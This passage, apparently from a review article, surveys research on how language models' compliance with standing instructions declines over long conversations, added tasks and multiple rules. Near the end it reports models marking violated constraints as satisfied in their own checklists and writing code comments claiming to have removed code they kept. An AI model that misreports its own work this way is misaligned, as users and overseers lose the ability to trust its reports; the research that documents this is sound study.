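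The padding condition tested whether added length alone raises the violation rate. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the extra tools raised the rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and neutral padding accounted for only 38% of that increase. In Llama 3.3 70B, the tools raised the rate by 7.3 points, and padding accounted for none of it. The padding was longer than the tool descriptions, at 620 tokens per description compared with 482. If violations rose only because the rules made up a smaller share of the text, padding should have raised the rate at least as much as the tool descriptions did. The content of the added text evidently mattered more than its length.

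There are no published results for individual rules for either of these two models, so the padding condition cannot explain Mistral's use of bullet points. In Mistral, the extra tools added 10,000 tokens and reduced compliance with the bullet ban from 73% to 50% at turn 5. By turn 25, something else had already made the rule ineffective, and compliance was 20% with or without the extra tools.

In other tasks, longer input alone can reduce a model's accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, gave models the information needed to solve a problem, followed by irrelevant text and then a question. In a separate check, they asked the models to copy out the information and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy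 on the problems was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

Du and colleagues then masked the irrelevant text so that the model could not attend to it. The masked tokens could not dilute attention to the useful text and only increased the distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47%. In another test, the researchers put the information right next to the question and placed 30,000 blank spaces before both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points. They suggest that training leaves models less able to work at positions far into a text.

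This effect was much weaker in larger commercial models. With 30,000 spaces between the information and the question, GPT-4o's score did not drop on the addition task, but fell by one point on multiple-choice questions and seven on maths word problems. Gemini 2.0's score on the word problems rose by about six points. These tasks test the use of facts on request, not compliance with a standing instruction. The results do show that a model may be able to repeat a piece of text but not use it, and that length can do harm in ways other than dilution.

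### The influence of earlier replies

Gamage acknowledges that the models' own violations may have contributed to the decline, because each one stayed in the conversation for the model to imitate. Separating the effect of past violations from the effect of length requires comparing conversations of the same length with different histories. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, using four open models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families.

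The researchers wrote 28 instructions, such as "Respond in three sentences" or a ban on the word "hate", and put one at the start of each conversation. They filled the conversation with questions and answers from an existing dataset. In one version they edited every answer to follow the instruction, in another they edited every answer to break it, and in a third they left the answers unchanged. The model then answered one final question. Half of these questions were ordinary, and half invited an answer that broke the instruction, such as a request for the opposite of love when the word "hate" was banned.

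The researchers also ran every version without the instruction. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B, with each figure based on 280 test questions.

| Earlier replies | Instruction at the start? | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow it | Yes | 83% | 82% | 78% |
| All follow it | No | 51% | 56% | 59% |
| Left as they were | Yes | 63% | 53% | 49% |
| Left as they were | No | 38% | 33% | 35% |
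| All break it | Yes | 59% | 31% | 16% |
| All break it | No | 17% | 13% | 9% |

After 50 turns, compliance was 78% when the conversation history followed the rule and 16% when it broke the rule. Length cannot explain this difference, because the two sets of conversations were almost equally long. The 50-turn conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, so compliance can fall sharply without a very long text.

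The rows without the instruction show how much of this was imitation. After 50 turns of compliant replies, the model followed the instruction 59% of the time without having seen it. Some of those replies complied by accident, since it is easy to avoid a forbidden word, but the rate was only 9% when the earlier replies broke the rule.

Subtracting each row without the instruction from the row above it gives the instruction's effect. Between 10 and 50 turns, this effect shrank from 32.5 to 18 percentage points when the earlier replies were compliant, and from 42 to 7.5 when they broke the rule. Compliant replies largely hid the decline because the model increasingly copied them, while rule-breaking replies made the decline worse. A high score late in a conversation may therefore come from copying and be weak evidence that the instruction still has an effect.

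Copying could also explain much of the difference between Gamage's requirements and bans. "STATUS:" at the start of a response is an obvious pattern for the model to repeat, while the absence of bullet points is less obvious. Gamage doubts that copying is the main cause because some models often omitted the required strings early on. But if models were copying, compliance should improve as examples accumulate, as it did in Nemotron. In the plain condition, the share of its summaries with the incident number rose from 37% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 25, and the share with the AUDIT-OK tag rose from 43% to 87%.

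In each of Robinette and colleagues' conversation histories, either every reply followed the rule or every reply broke it, which is more extreme than most real conversations. The models also date from 2024. Still, the experiment gives the clearest evidence that a conversation's content can affect compliance far more than its length does.

### Decline within a single long answer

Compliance can also fall without any further messages from a user. In *LongGenbench*, Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) had ten models write very long documents, such as a diary with an entry for every week of the year or a plan for a 100-floor skyscraper. Each prompt contained five instructions about single places in the document, such as a law firm on the 54th floor; one about a range, such as a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9; and one that recurred, such as a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th upwards.

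The models followed the instructions less often as the document grew, and compliance fell markedly after about 4,000 tokens. They did worst on the recurring instructions. In the shorter tasks, which called for about 16,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini wrote 97% of the required sections but carried out only 33% of the specific instructions.

These documents test more than drift. An instruction about the 54th floor applies only once, so it is closer to a test of prospective memory. A recurring garden is closer to a standing instruction, but the model also has to keep count of the floors. Some models stopped early or skipped sections, and about 45% of the long outputs contained substantial repetition, so the decline in compliance was part of a broader decline in quality. Even so, the results show that a model can lose track of its instructions when the only new text it reads is its own.

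### Results for more recent models

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for constraint neglect, which they call state integrity collapse. Each conversation had one rule, followed by related questions that did not repeat it. They tested the models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, and counted a reply as successful only if it both followed the rule and answered the user's request.

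The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, with no steady decline in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. It succeeded in only 64% of tests at turn 3 and 54% at turn 12, so most of its difficulty was already present at turn 3. The other six models each changed by at most four points, or one test in 25.

Zhu and Yuan also asked the model to restate the rule, and it did so correctly in 70 of the 79 failures. But in a smaller check, Gemini restated the rule in none of ten cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only one. In at least one of those cases, Claude followed the rule but refused to say what it was, so a failed recall test can reflect unwillingness to answer.

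Logical rules failed most often and facts about the user least often. In one example, a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product over $50, and eight turns later it suggested $349 headphones. The ranking of the other types is uncertain because the published tables conflict. One lists two failures in 125 tests for GPT-5.4-mini, but the breakdown by type implies about fourteen. The average for personas is 89.7% in one place and 95.2% in another.

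Zhu and Yuan found mixed evidence that compliance falls as conversations grow longer. In their pilot with 40 scenarios, success rates fell between turn 12 and turn 50 from 96% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4, from 54% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 100% to 95% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. They then tested the six models other than Gemini on numerical, format and logical rules, this time scoring only whether the reply followed the rule. The models complied in 68 of 72 tests at turn 12, 69 at turn 30 and 65 at turn 50, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.4 did equally well at turns 12 and 50. Five of the seven failures at turn 50 involved counting something within the reply, which suggests that the models had more trouble carrying out the rule than remembering it.

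The two tests used different rules, which may explain why GPT-5.4's score fell in only one of them. The scoring may also matter, because the pilot penalised replies that followed the rule but did not properly answer the user. In a small audit that scored rule-following and task completion separately, DeepSeek-v4-Flash followed the rule in all ten replies but completed the user's request in only five. A fall in the combined score may therefore have little to do with whether the model followed the rule.

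Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, found no effect of length on compliance in conversations of four to ten user turns. They tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Programs checked each final reply against format rules that the user had given at different points. The models satisfied only 37.5% of these rules on average, but they followed rules from the opening message as often as rules from the last one. Many of the rules were difficult at any length, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text.

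GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies in these conversations, so most of the tested models did not have their own mistakes to imitate. The test therefore isolates the effect of a few extra turns well, but it is less representative of a real conversation, where one violation can lead to another.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on format rules in Xu and colleagues' test but by far the worst overall score in Zhu and Yuan's. Its poor results in Zhu and Yuan's test may therefore be due more to the model version, its settings or the scoring than to a general inability to keep following a rule.

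The evidence of decline is stronger in longer conversations. In the 50-turn test by Canaverde and colleagues, accuracy fell even when the model had only one constraint to follow. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) also lists the decay of inconspicuous constraints as one of the three main causes of errors in its multi-turn tests.

None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models from earlier in the year show little sign of a general decline within about ten turns, and their results at 50 turns depend on the model, the rule and the scoring. Compliance fell steeply and much sooner in Mistral and Qwen models from the same period, at least on rules that conflict with their usual way of writing.

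### Does restating the rule help?

Gamage recommends repeating the rules at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. These intervals are based on when compliance with the ban on bullet points fell below 50%. Gamage states that repeating the rules restores compliance but doesn't report testing this.

Robinette and colleagues tested repetition by putting the instruction in every user message. For Llama 3 70B at 50 turns, this raised compliance from 78% to 85% when the earlier replies followed the instruction, and from 16% to 31% when they broke it. Compliance was therefore much lower with 50 copies of the instruction and bad examples than with one copy and good examples. Repetition may have partly undermined itself when the earlier replies broke the instruction, because the history then contained 49 reminders that the assistant had apparently failed to follow.

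They also tested reminders after a single mistake. They inserted one rule-breaking reply into an otherwise compliant conversation, let the model continue for four turns, and repeated the instruction after any violation. At 50 turns, the reminders raised final compliance from 76% to 82.5% in Llama 3 70B and from 32% to 76% in Gemma 2 27B. The gain for Gemma 2 may be exaggerated, because its score without reminders was surprisingly low compared with the 42.5% it scored in the earlier experiment, after a history made up entirely of rule-breaking replies.

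Shortening the conversation can also help. When Robinette and colleagues replaced the history with a summary followed by the instruction, Gemma 2's compliance reached 79%. For maths problems, Du and colleagues asked the model to copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem from that copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of irrelevant text, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Both methods move the important text closer to the model's answer and remove other material, so it is unclear which change helped.

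Zhu and Yuan tried a reminder after each of the 79 failures in their study. Based on their published rates, the models recovered fully in 49 cases, partly in 18 and not at all in 12. Gemini recovered fully in only 53% of its cases. Some of these recoveries might have happened on a second attempt without a reminder. A more elaborate method showed the model the rule at every turn, checked each reply and allowed up to two retries. At turn 12, this method raised Gemini's success rate from 54% to 78.4%, while a simple reminder raised it to 65.6%.

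Automatic reminders can also make a model follow a rule that no longer applies. Zhu and Yuan tested this in conversations where the user had changed or cancelled the original rule. Without a reminder, the models followed the old rule in one of 35 cases. When software kept inserting the old rule, they followed it in 26. Updating the reminder to match the user's latest request reduced that number to zero.

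## Does compliance fall when the task gets harder or the rules multiply?

Models also break rules in short prompts, where neither a long text nor a history of bad examples can be the cause. Avni Mittal's *Did You Forget What I Asked?* treats formatting rules as a test of prospective memory. It uses 90 short requests, each with a rule that a program can check, such as writing only in capitals. A second task follows in the same message: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more arithmetic problems, or a news article to summarise. Even the prompts with an article averaged fewer than 900 tokens.

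### A second task in the same prompt

Mittal measures what the second task costs with a "forgetting delta":

Δ = CR(I alone) − CR(I + T)

The table shows the compliance rate (CR), the percentage of replies that follow the rule. "I alone" is the original request with its rule, and T is the added task. For example, o4-mini followed the rule in 86.1% of replies to the original requests and 71.1% when three arithmetic problems were added, so Δ = 86.1 − 71.1 = 15.0 percentage points.

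| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| News summary | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Mittal's abstract gives the drop in compliance as 2 to 21 points, but the drops in the full results range from 1.1 to 19.5. Adding problems did not always lower compliance, since DeepSeek and Llama both complied more often when given three problems than when given one.

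Δ counts any fall in compliance as forgetting, whatever the cause. In 51 of the 187 failures that Mittal inspected, the model used the required format for the first task and a different one for the second. In one case, the prompt asked for exactly three names for a dog, as bullet points. o4-mini gave three, then set out its arithmetic in four lines that began with dashes, and the program counted seven bullets. Many readers would say o4-mini had followed the instruction. The prompts introduced the second task with "Additionally, please also complete the following", which leaves it unclear whether a rule attached to the first task also covers the second. Some of the measured forgetting probably occurred because the model took the rule to apply only to the first task.

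The same problem affects the most striking result, that compliance fell most for rules that apply at the end of a reply. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and 17 in each of the other models, though only six prompts tested this rule. Mittal suggests that the instruction has lost its influence by the time the model reaches the end. But the added task always came second, so a model working in order wrote the closing phrase before it had done the added task. For example, o4-mini ended a rap with the required "Peace!" and then wrote the news summary. Putting the added task first would show how much of the loss comes from the order.

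Mittal also tried a prompt that labelled the rule as important and ended with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, but this prompt left out the original writing request, so the model had less to do. A separate experiment with one to five rules gives a cleaner estimate of the reminder's effect, because its prompts differed only in the final reminder. Adding the reminder raised the share of replies that followed every rule by an average of 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek.

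Formatting rules can also make a model worse at the task itself. In Mittal's tests, o4-mini's accuracy on a single arithmetic problem fell from 93.3% to 85.9% when a formatting rule was added. Mittal's largest reported drop, from 93% to 27%, compares one problem without a formatting rule to three problems with a rule. Accuracy was also higher with five problems (53.7%) than with three (26.7%), which is hard to reconcile with an effect that grows with the number of problems.

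### Acting when the moment comes

Mittal's prompts stated the rule outright, whereas *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on something that a user has only mentioned. In one scenario, a user says that their cello is in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things and later announces that they have arrived. The model should then bring up the cello. In a second version, the user's last message also contains an unrelated request. In a third, the danger of leaving the cello behind has already passed, so the model should not mention it.

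GPT-4o gave the right warning in 62.9% of the basic scenarios but only 22.3% of those with an extra request. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, scored 98.2% and 91.6%. However, GPT-5.2 correctly gave no warning in only 43.9% of the scenarios where the danger had passed, compared with 82.7% for GPT-4o, so its high scores partly reflect a tendency to warn too often. This tendency doesn't explain the gain from reasoning, because with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 gave needless warnings about as often but scored only 64.6% on the scenarios with an extra request.

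In one group of scenarios, the user states a policy, such as doing one thing only after another, which is close to a standing instruction. GPT-4.1 applied these policies in 96.2% of the basic scenarios, but in only 64.7% when the last message held another request. The extra request adds few words, so length cannot explain so large a drop. When the user also explicitly asked for a warning, the 64.7% rose to 87.2%. In scenarios like the one with the cello, without the distracting request, explicitly asking for a warning raised GPT-4.1's score from 57.4% to 100%. Much of what looks like poor memory in these tests is therefore a failure to infer that the user would want a warning.

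Longer conversations made spontaneous warnings much rarer. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o still answered at least 98% of direct questions about the earlier facts, but gave fewer than 40% of the warnings, down from over 90% in the shortest version. The warning rate stayed around 90% in the policy scenarios. Zhang and colleagues point out that in those scenarios the user's last message usually repeats words from the policy, which makes the message a good cue for recalling it. In most of the other groups, more than 94% of the final messages shared no content words with the fact the model needed.

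Zhang and colleagues also placed a competition maths problem before the final message and had a Qwen3 reasoning model try to solve it first. The share of correct warnings fell from about 76% after the problems that took the least reasoning to about 40% after those that took the most. But the reasoning stayed in the conversation, so harder problems also put more text, up to 50,000 tokens, between the fact and the point where the model needed it. To separate difficulty from length, the researchers compared runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The model gave the warning in 47.1% of the 272 runs where it had solved the problem and in 37.8% of the 143 where it had not. The researchers think this suggests that failed attempts leave the model less spare capacity. The gap is suggestive at best, since a simple test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.07.

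### How many rules at once?

The highest rule counts come from IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that asks for a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalysed the reports from 24 model configurations and found that they included 92% to 100% of the words when there were 10 and 7% to 69% when there were 500. Using each word once is enough, so IFScale tests how well a model works through a checklist rather than how well it keeps to a standing instruction.

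*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tests each rule many times within one task. The model copies a meaningless text and replaces certain words according to a list, so a rule applies every time its word appears. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 replacement rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word needed replacing, the number dropped to 18 or 19. Compliance therefore depends on how often the model has to apply its rules as well as how many it has. The human experiments also separated these two factors.

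For ordinary writing rules, the most thorough study is Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. Vasileva gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, short writing tasks with one to twelve rules and checked every rule with a program. The average chance of following any one rule, when there were k of them, closely fitted this formula:

chance of following one rule = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

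With eight rules, this gives 72.0% × 0.922⁷, or about 41%. The models followed all eight in only 5.7% of replies. GPT-5.5 did best, but its rate of perfect replies fell below 50% at seven rules. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below 50% at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

The collapse that Vasileva calls a phase transition can happen without any sudden change inside the model. Breaking one rule made a model only slightly more likely to break another, so the chance of a perfect reply is roughly the product of the chances of following each rule. A model that follows each of eight rules 90% of the time will follow all eight in 0.9⁸, or 43%, of its replies. The same calculation with the average of 41% gives less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%, because that average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones. Multiplication can also explain a result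 in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules almost no reply from any model was free of violations, however the prompt presented the rules. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would produce a perfect reply only 1.7% of the time.

The fall from 72% to 41% for a single rule still needs explaining, and its size varied greatly between rules. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed each rule in Vasileva's experiment.

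| Rule | As the only rule | Average over 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98 | 90 |
| Use no digits | 99 | 83 |
| Include given words | 98 | 80 |
| Include a bullet list | 99 | 67 |
| Write a set number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
| Write a set number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 |
| Avoid a given letter | 47 | 51 |

Many of the failures were near misses. For example, a 48-word reply breaks a rule that requires 50 words, but the rule clearly influenced it. Compliance fell fastest for rules where near misses were common, which suggests that the models often adjusted their replies to follow a rule but failed to meet it. Asking the models to plan before writing did not raise the number of rules they could handle, but giving them five attempts and counting the best one raised it by one or two.

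Some researchers attribute more of the decline to conflict between rules. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call such conflict an important factor. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew up to 20 rules at random from a pool of 22. The share of rules followed fell from about 96% with one rule to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. But 15 of the 231 possible pairs are logically incompatible, such as a limit of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A prompt with 20 of the 22 rules nearly always contains at least one such pair, so a perfect score on those prompts was usually impossible.

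Vasileva's software rejected incompatible combinations of rules, including about 98% of the sets of twelve it drew, which helps explain why the rules in that study seemed to interfere so little. Anand and Chattaraj found that roughly one in ten pairs of rules failed together more often than their separate failure rates predicted, even among pairs that a model could satisfy. For instance, no reply combined exactly five bullet points with a section on assumptions. Developers rarely screen their prompts for such clashes, so real prompts may be more like Anand and Chattaraj's.

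### A habit that competes with the instruction

The Stroop task has one rule, which is to name the ink colour of each word instead of reading the word. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave models this task using images of word lists. According to *AI fails classic attention test*, a June 2026 press release from PNAS Nexus, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly when the list had five words that all conflicted with their ink. Its accuracy fell to 57% with 10 words and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to 20 words, then fell to 24% at 40. When some words matched their ink, a mixture that also exposes lapses in people, accuracy on the conflicting words dropped to nearly zero.

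The models could evidently see the colours and work through a list, so poor colour recognition does not seem to explain their errors. Patel said in an interview for *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) that the models named colours almost perfectly when the coloured text was a row of Xs. Accuracy also stayed excellent when words and colours matched, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. Image processing could still contribute if the part of the model that converts a picture into vectors represents a written word more strongly than its colour.

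Model age also explains little, at least for models released up to 2025. PNAS Nexus reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but doesn't give separate figures for them.

Reasoning and tools matter more. Patel told Dolan that models tend to solve the task perfectly when they write and run code. Patel regards code and written reasoning as ways to get around the test, much as a person might blur their vision to avoid reading the words. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how well a model suppresses a habit, but a user who wants the colours named would count the answer from the code as following the instruction.

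The experiment varied the lists but not the architecture, so it cannot establish the abstract's conclusion that transformer attention is "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts. Patel also told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, which suggests that the failures depend as much on what the models had learned as on how they are built. Their training data contains far more examples of reading words than of naming colours. The models may also be copying their own mistakes. A model answers a 40-word list one word after another, so after a few slips its own output contains examples of reading the word. If copying were the cause, errors should cluster after the first slip, which accuracy at each position in the list would show.

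*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models, most of them without reasoning, on a text-only version of the task that replaces the ink with a written colour label. Conflict between word and label lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 55.5%, a loss of 37 points, compared with 5 points in people doing the ordinary task. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters lost only about 4 points more than people did, a difference within the margin of error. Only three of the nine showed more interference than people.

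Large transformers can therefore resist this kind of conflict without help from code, which counts against a general architectural limit. This result does not contradict the collapse on long lists, because Hou and colleagues' models gave one answer at a time. Size is not clearly the reason for the better results, since the trend across all 54 models was not reliable. An earlier study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), used the flanker task, where the correct response depends on the middle letter of a string and the letters around it may correspond to the other response. Six open models, some with about 70 billion parameters, were nearly perfect when the letters agreed but scored only 40% to 60% when they conflicted. Those scores are close to guessing between two responses, and de Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models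 may have had trouble finding the middle letter.

### Are prohibitions safer than requirements?

Compliance with prohibitions barely fell in Mittal's experiments. No model broke a ban on particular words more often when an arithmetic problem was added, and only DeepSeek became worse at avoiding commas, by 11 points. With up to five rules at once, models followed the comma ban 100% of the time and the word bans at least 99% of the time. In Gamage's long conversations, however, a ban on bullet points was among the first rules that models broke.

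Much of this conflict disappears when similar bans are compared. Mittal's bans cover single words and characters, and Gamage's models also mostly obeyed a ban on the word "however". Mittal did not test a ban on bullet points, which organise a whole reply. Anand and Chattaraj likewise found that compliance held up best for rules about words as the number of rules grew, and worst for rules about format and length, whether they forbade something or required it.

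Bans on words may be easy to follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o avoided forbidden keywords in 95% of replies when that was the only rule, but used a particular character the required number of times in only 62%. A reply may well leave out a forbidden keyword by chance. Chance cannot explain why GPT-4o followed the comma ban every time, because ordinary prose is full of commas.

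Mittal argues that models keep following bans because every new token gives them another chance to apply the rule. Vasileva instead attributes this to avoiding a word being a simple decision that needs no tracking. The ban on a letter tests these explanations because it applies to every word the model writes. If Mittal were right, it should have been among the rules followed most reliably. But the models broke it about half the time even when it was the only rule, and most violations came in the first fifth of the reply. Compliance with a rule that kept word lengths within a range, which also applies to every word, fell from 82% when it was the only rule to an average of 47%. Vasileva's explanation fits these results better, although adding more rules did not make the letter ban harder to follow.

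Vasileva also wrote prompts with two rules that no reply could satisfy together, to see which one the models would break. When a prompt banned digits but required numbers with a given sum, the models followed the ban in 91% of replies and never gave numbers with that sum. But when a prompt banned the letter "e" and required a word such as "telephone", they included the word in 73% of replies and never followed the ban, so models evidently have no general preference for prohibitions.

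It is unclear whether a heavy workload in a short prompt would also make a model break a ban on bullet points. If the model still obeyed the ban, the earlier replies in Gamage's conversations would become a more likely cause of the violations there.

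## Can models restate the rules they are breaking?

The simplest way to check whether a model has lost track of a rule it is breaking is to ask it to restate the rule. Kruthof did this in the experiment with research proposals, a benchmark called DriftBench. Violations in such proposals are easy to miss because a study plan that exceeds its budget can still look complete, whereas code that breaks a requirement may fail a test.

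### How DriftBench works

Kruthof wrote 38 research briefs in 24 fields. Each has an objective, five to eight hard constraints, and three to five "banned moves", which are additions the model must not make. For example, one brief is for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the size of measles outbreaks. The study must exclude counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, and simulating the spread of the disease is a banned move. Kruthof told the models in the system prompt to refuse any refinement that would break a hard constraint and to end every answer with a checklist of the constraints.

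Seven models worked on the briefs in four conditions, which gave 2,116 runs for analysis. In the single-shot condition, the model wrote one proposal. In the other three, the model wrote a first proposal, received more messages from the user, and was then asked for a final version. In the neutral condition, those messages were "Continue.", sent four times. In the pressure condition, the user asked for more novelty, a clearer mechanism, an extra component and a tighter causal story. The checkpointed condition used the same requests and added two turns that required the model to reflect on the brief.

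For the restatement probe, Kruthof's software copied the conversation after each of the first five turns and asked the model to "reproduce the following from the original brief exactly", listing the objective, the hard constraints and the banned moves. A judge model later scored the final proposal from 0 to 4. A proposal scored 4 if it respected every hard constraint, 3 if it stretched one or handled it ambiguously, and 2 if it clearly violated one.

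The knows-but-violates rate is the share of pressure runs in which the model restated at least 80% of the constraints and banned moves after turn 5, but its final proposal scored below 4. The table sorts the 530 pressure runs, using scores from Claude Opus 4.6 and counts calculated from the published rates.

| | Proposal scores 4 | Proposal scores below 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the brief correctly | 266 | 264 (knows but violates) |
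| Does not restate it correctly | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is empty because every model passed the recall test in every run. Gemini 3.1 Pro at first seemed to fail some runs because its answers hit a length limit, but it passed them all when Kruthof raised the limit. A stricter check of 304 answers, which accepted only near-verbatim wording, changed only one result.

Since no run failed the recall test, the knows-but-violates rate is the same as the ordinary rate of non-compliance. It also counts proposals that broke a constraint from the start, so a high rate does not by itself show drift. In Kruthof's original scoring, 33% of single-shot proposals scored below 4, compared with 31% in the neutral condition and 53% under pressure. Extra turns made little difference unless the user asked for improvements.

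Scores for each turn, available for two models, show the same effect. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of proposals scoring below 4 rose from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, when the user first asked for more novelty, and then to 87% at turn 5. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21%. Neither model's adherence dropped at turn 2 when the user only wrote "Continue." The conversations filled at most 6.3% of a model's context window.

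A run can count as "knows but violates" without any drift, as one of Flash-Lite's runs on the measles brief did. The model's first proposal set the minimum county size at 1,000 residents instead of 10,000. Every later checklist repeated the wrong number and marked the constraint as satisfied. The model also gave the wrong number in the probes after turns 2 and 4, but restated the constraint correctly after turn 5. The mistake came before any pressure, and the model may have just copied it from one proposal to the next.

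### Stretched rules and broken rules

The knows-but-violates rate depends heavily on which model does the judging. The table shows the rate under pressure, in per cent.

| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3 | 96.1 |
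| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4 | 96.1 |

Both judges used the same scoring guide on the same proposals, but GPT-5.4 scored them 0.535 points lower on average. About 85% of all scores under pressure were a 3 or a 4, on either side of the cut-off, so a slightly stricter judge moves many runs into the non-compliant group. The judges agreed much more closely on the effect of pressure. For each model, their estimates of the change in average score between the single-shot and pressure conditions differed by at most 0.18 points. The evidence that pressure lowers compliance is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single figure in the table.

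Most of the violations Opus found were mild. About 91% of its knows-but-violates cases scored 3, meaning the constraint was stretched but not broken, but GPT-5.4 scored about a third of its cases below 3. When Opus checked each constraint separately, the models failed to satisfy between 2.6% and 15.2% of them under pressure, depending on the model.

Some of these cases may not be violations. Kruthof had Opus recheck 50 constraints that a judge had marked as stretched or violated, without showing it the judge's verdicts. Opus's verdict matched the judge's in only 6 cases, differed in 19 and was inconclusive in 25. Many of the unclear proposals included a claim to meet a limit, such as a budget, but not enough detail to check it.

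Human raters, however, found more violations than the judge models did. Four people, including Kruthof, rated 110 proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them, and each proposal received three ratings. Based on the middle rating for each constraint, 2 of 26 single-shot proposals contained a clear violation, compared with 15 of 41 under pressure. Among the 486 constraints that both people and a judge model checked, people found 27 clear violations and the judge found none. The judge's copies included the model's closing checklist, which Kruthof had removed from the raters' copies, so the model's own claims of compliance may have influenced the judge's ratings. The raters also varied widely in strictness, marking between 15 and 86 violations in a set of 55 proposals. Even so, their ratings suggest that pressure causes real violations, not only borderline ones.

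Kruthof used the checkpoints to test whether going back over the brief would help. Qwen's knows-but-violates rate fell from 55% to 36%, and Claude Sonnet's fell from 99% to 87% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Llama, Flash-Lite and Gemini Pro improved by four points or less. Kruthof also tried a more specific reminder on four models. GPT-5.4-mini checked each draft and named any constraint the draft clearly violated. Only Flash-Lite clearly improved, from 76% to 50%. So for several models, most of the violations had a cause other than a missing reminder.

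### What a correct restatement shows

The brief was in the context throughout, so a model could pass the probe by finding the constraints and copying them. The probe therefore tests whether a model can find a rule when asked. It does not test memory, and it cannot show whether the rule influenced the model as it wrote the proposal. The question may itself prompt the model to consider the rule, so a model that never considered it while writing could still restate it perfectly.

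DriftBench's checklists provide a second source of evidence. Each answer was supposed to end with a checklist of the constraints, so they usually reappeared shortly before the model began its next draft. Distance from the original brief is therefore an unlikely cause of the violations. Among five of the models, a judge found 282 cases in which a final proposal stretched or violated a constraint. In 229 of these cases, the model had included the constraint in its own checklist, and it marked the constraint as satisfied in 223 of those and as unmet in none.

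These checklists suggest that "knows but violates" is slightly too strong. The models could state the rule, but there is little sign that they recognised that their proposals broke it. They may not have compared the proposals with the rule carefully, or they may have thought it acceptable to stretch it. A checklist at the end of a message also cannot show that the model had the rule in mind earlier, when it was designing the study.

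Models can also make false claims about their compliance in code comments. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) studied requirements that a user imposes and later withdraws, such as adding an extra function to every program. Models sometimes kept adding the function and wrote in a comment next to it that they had removed it.

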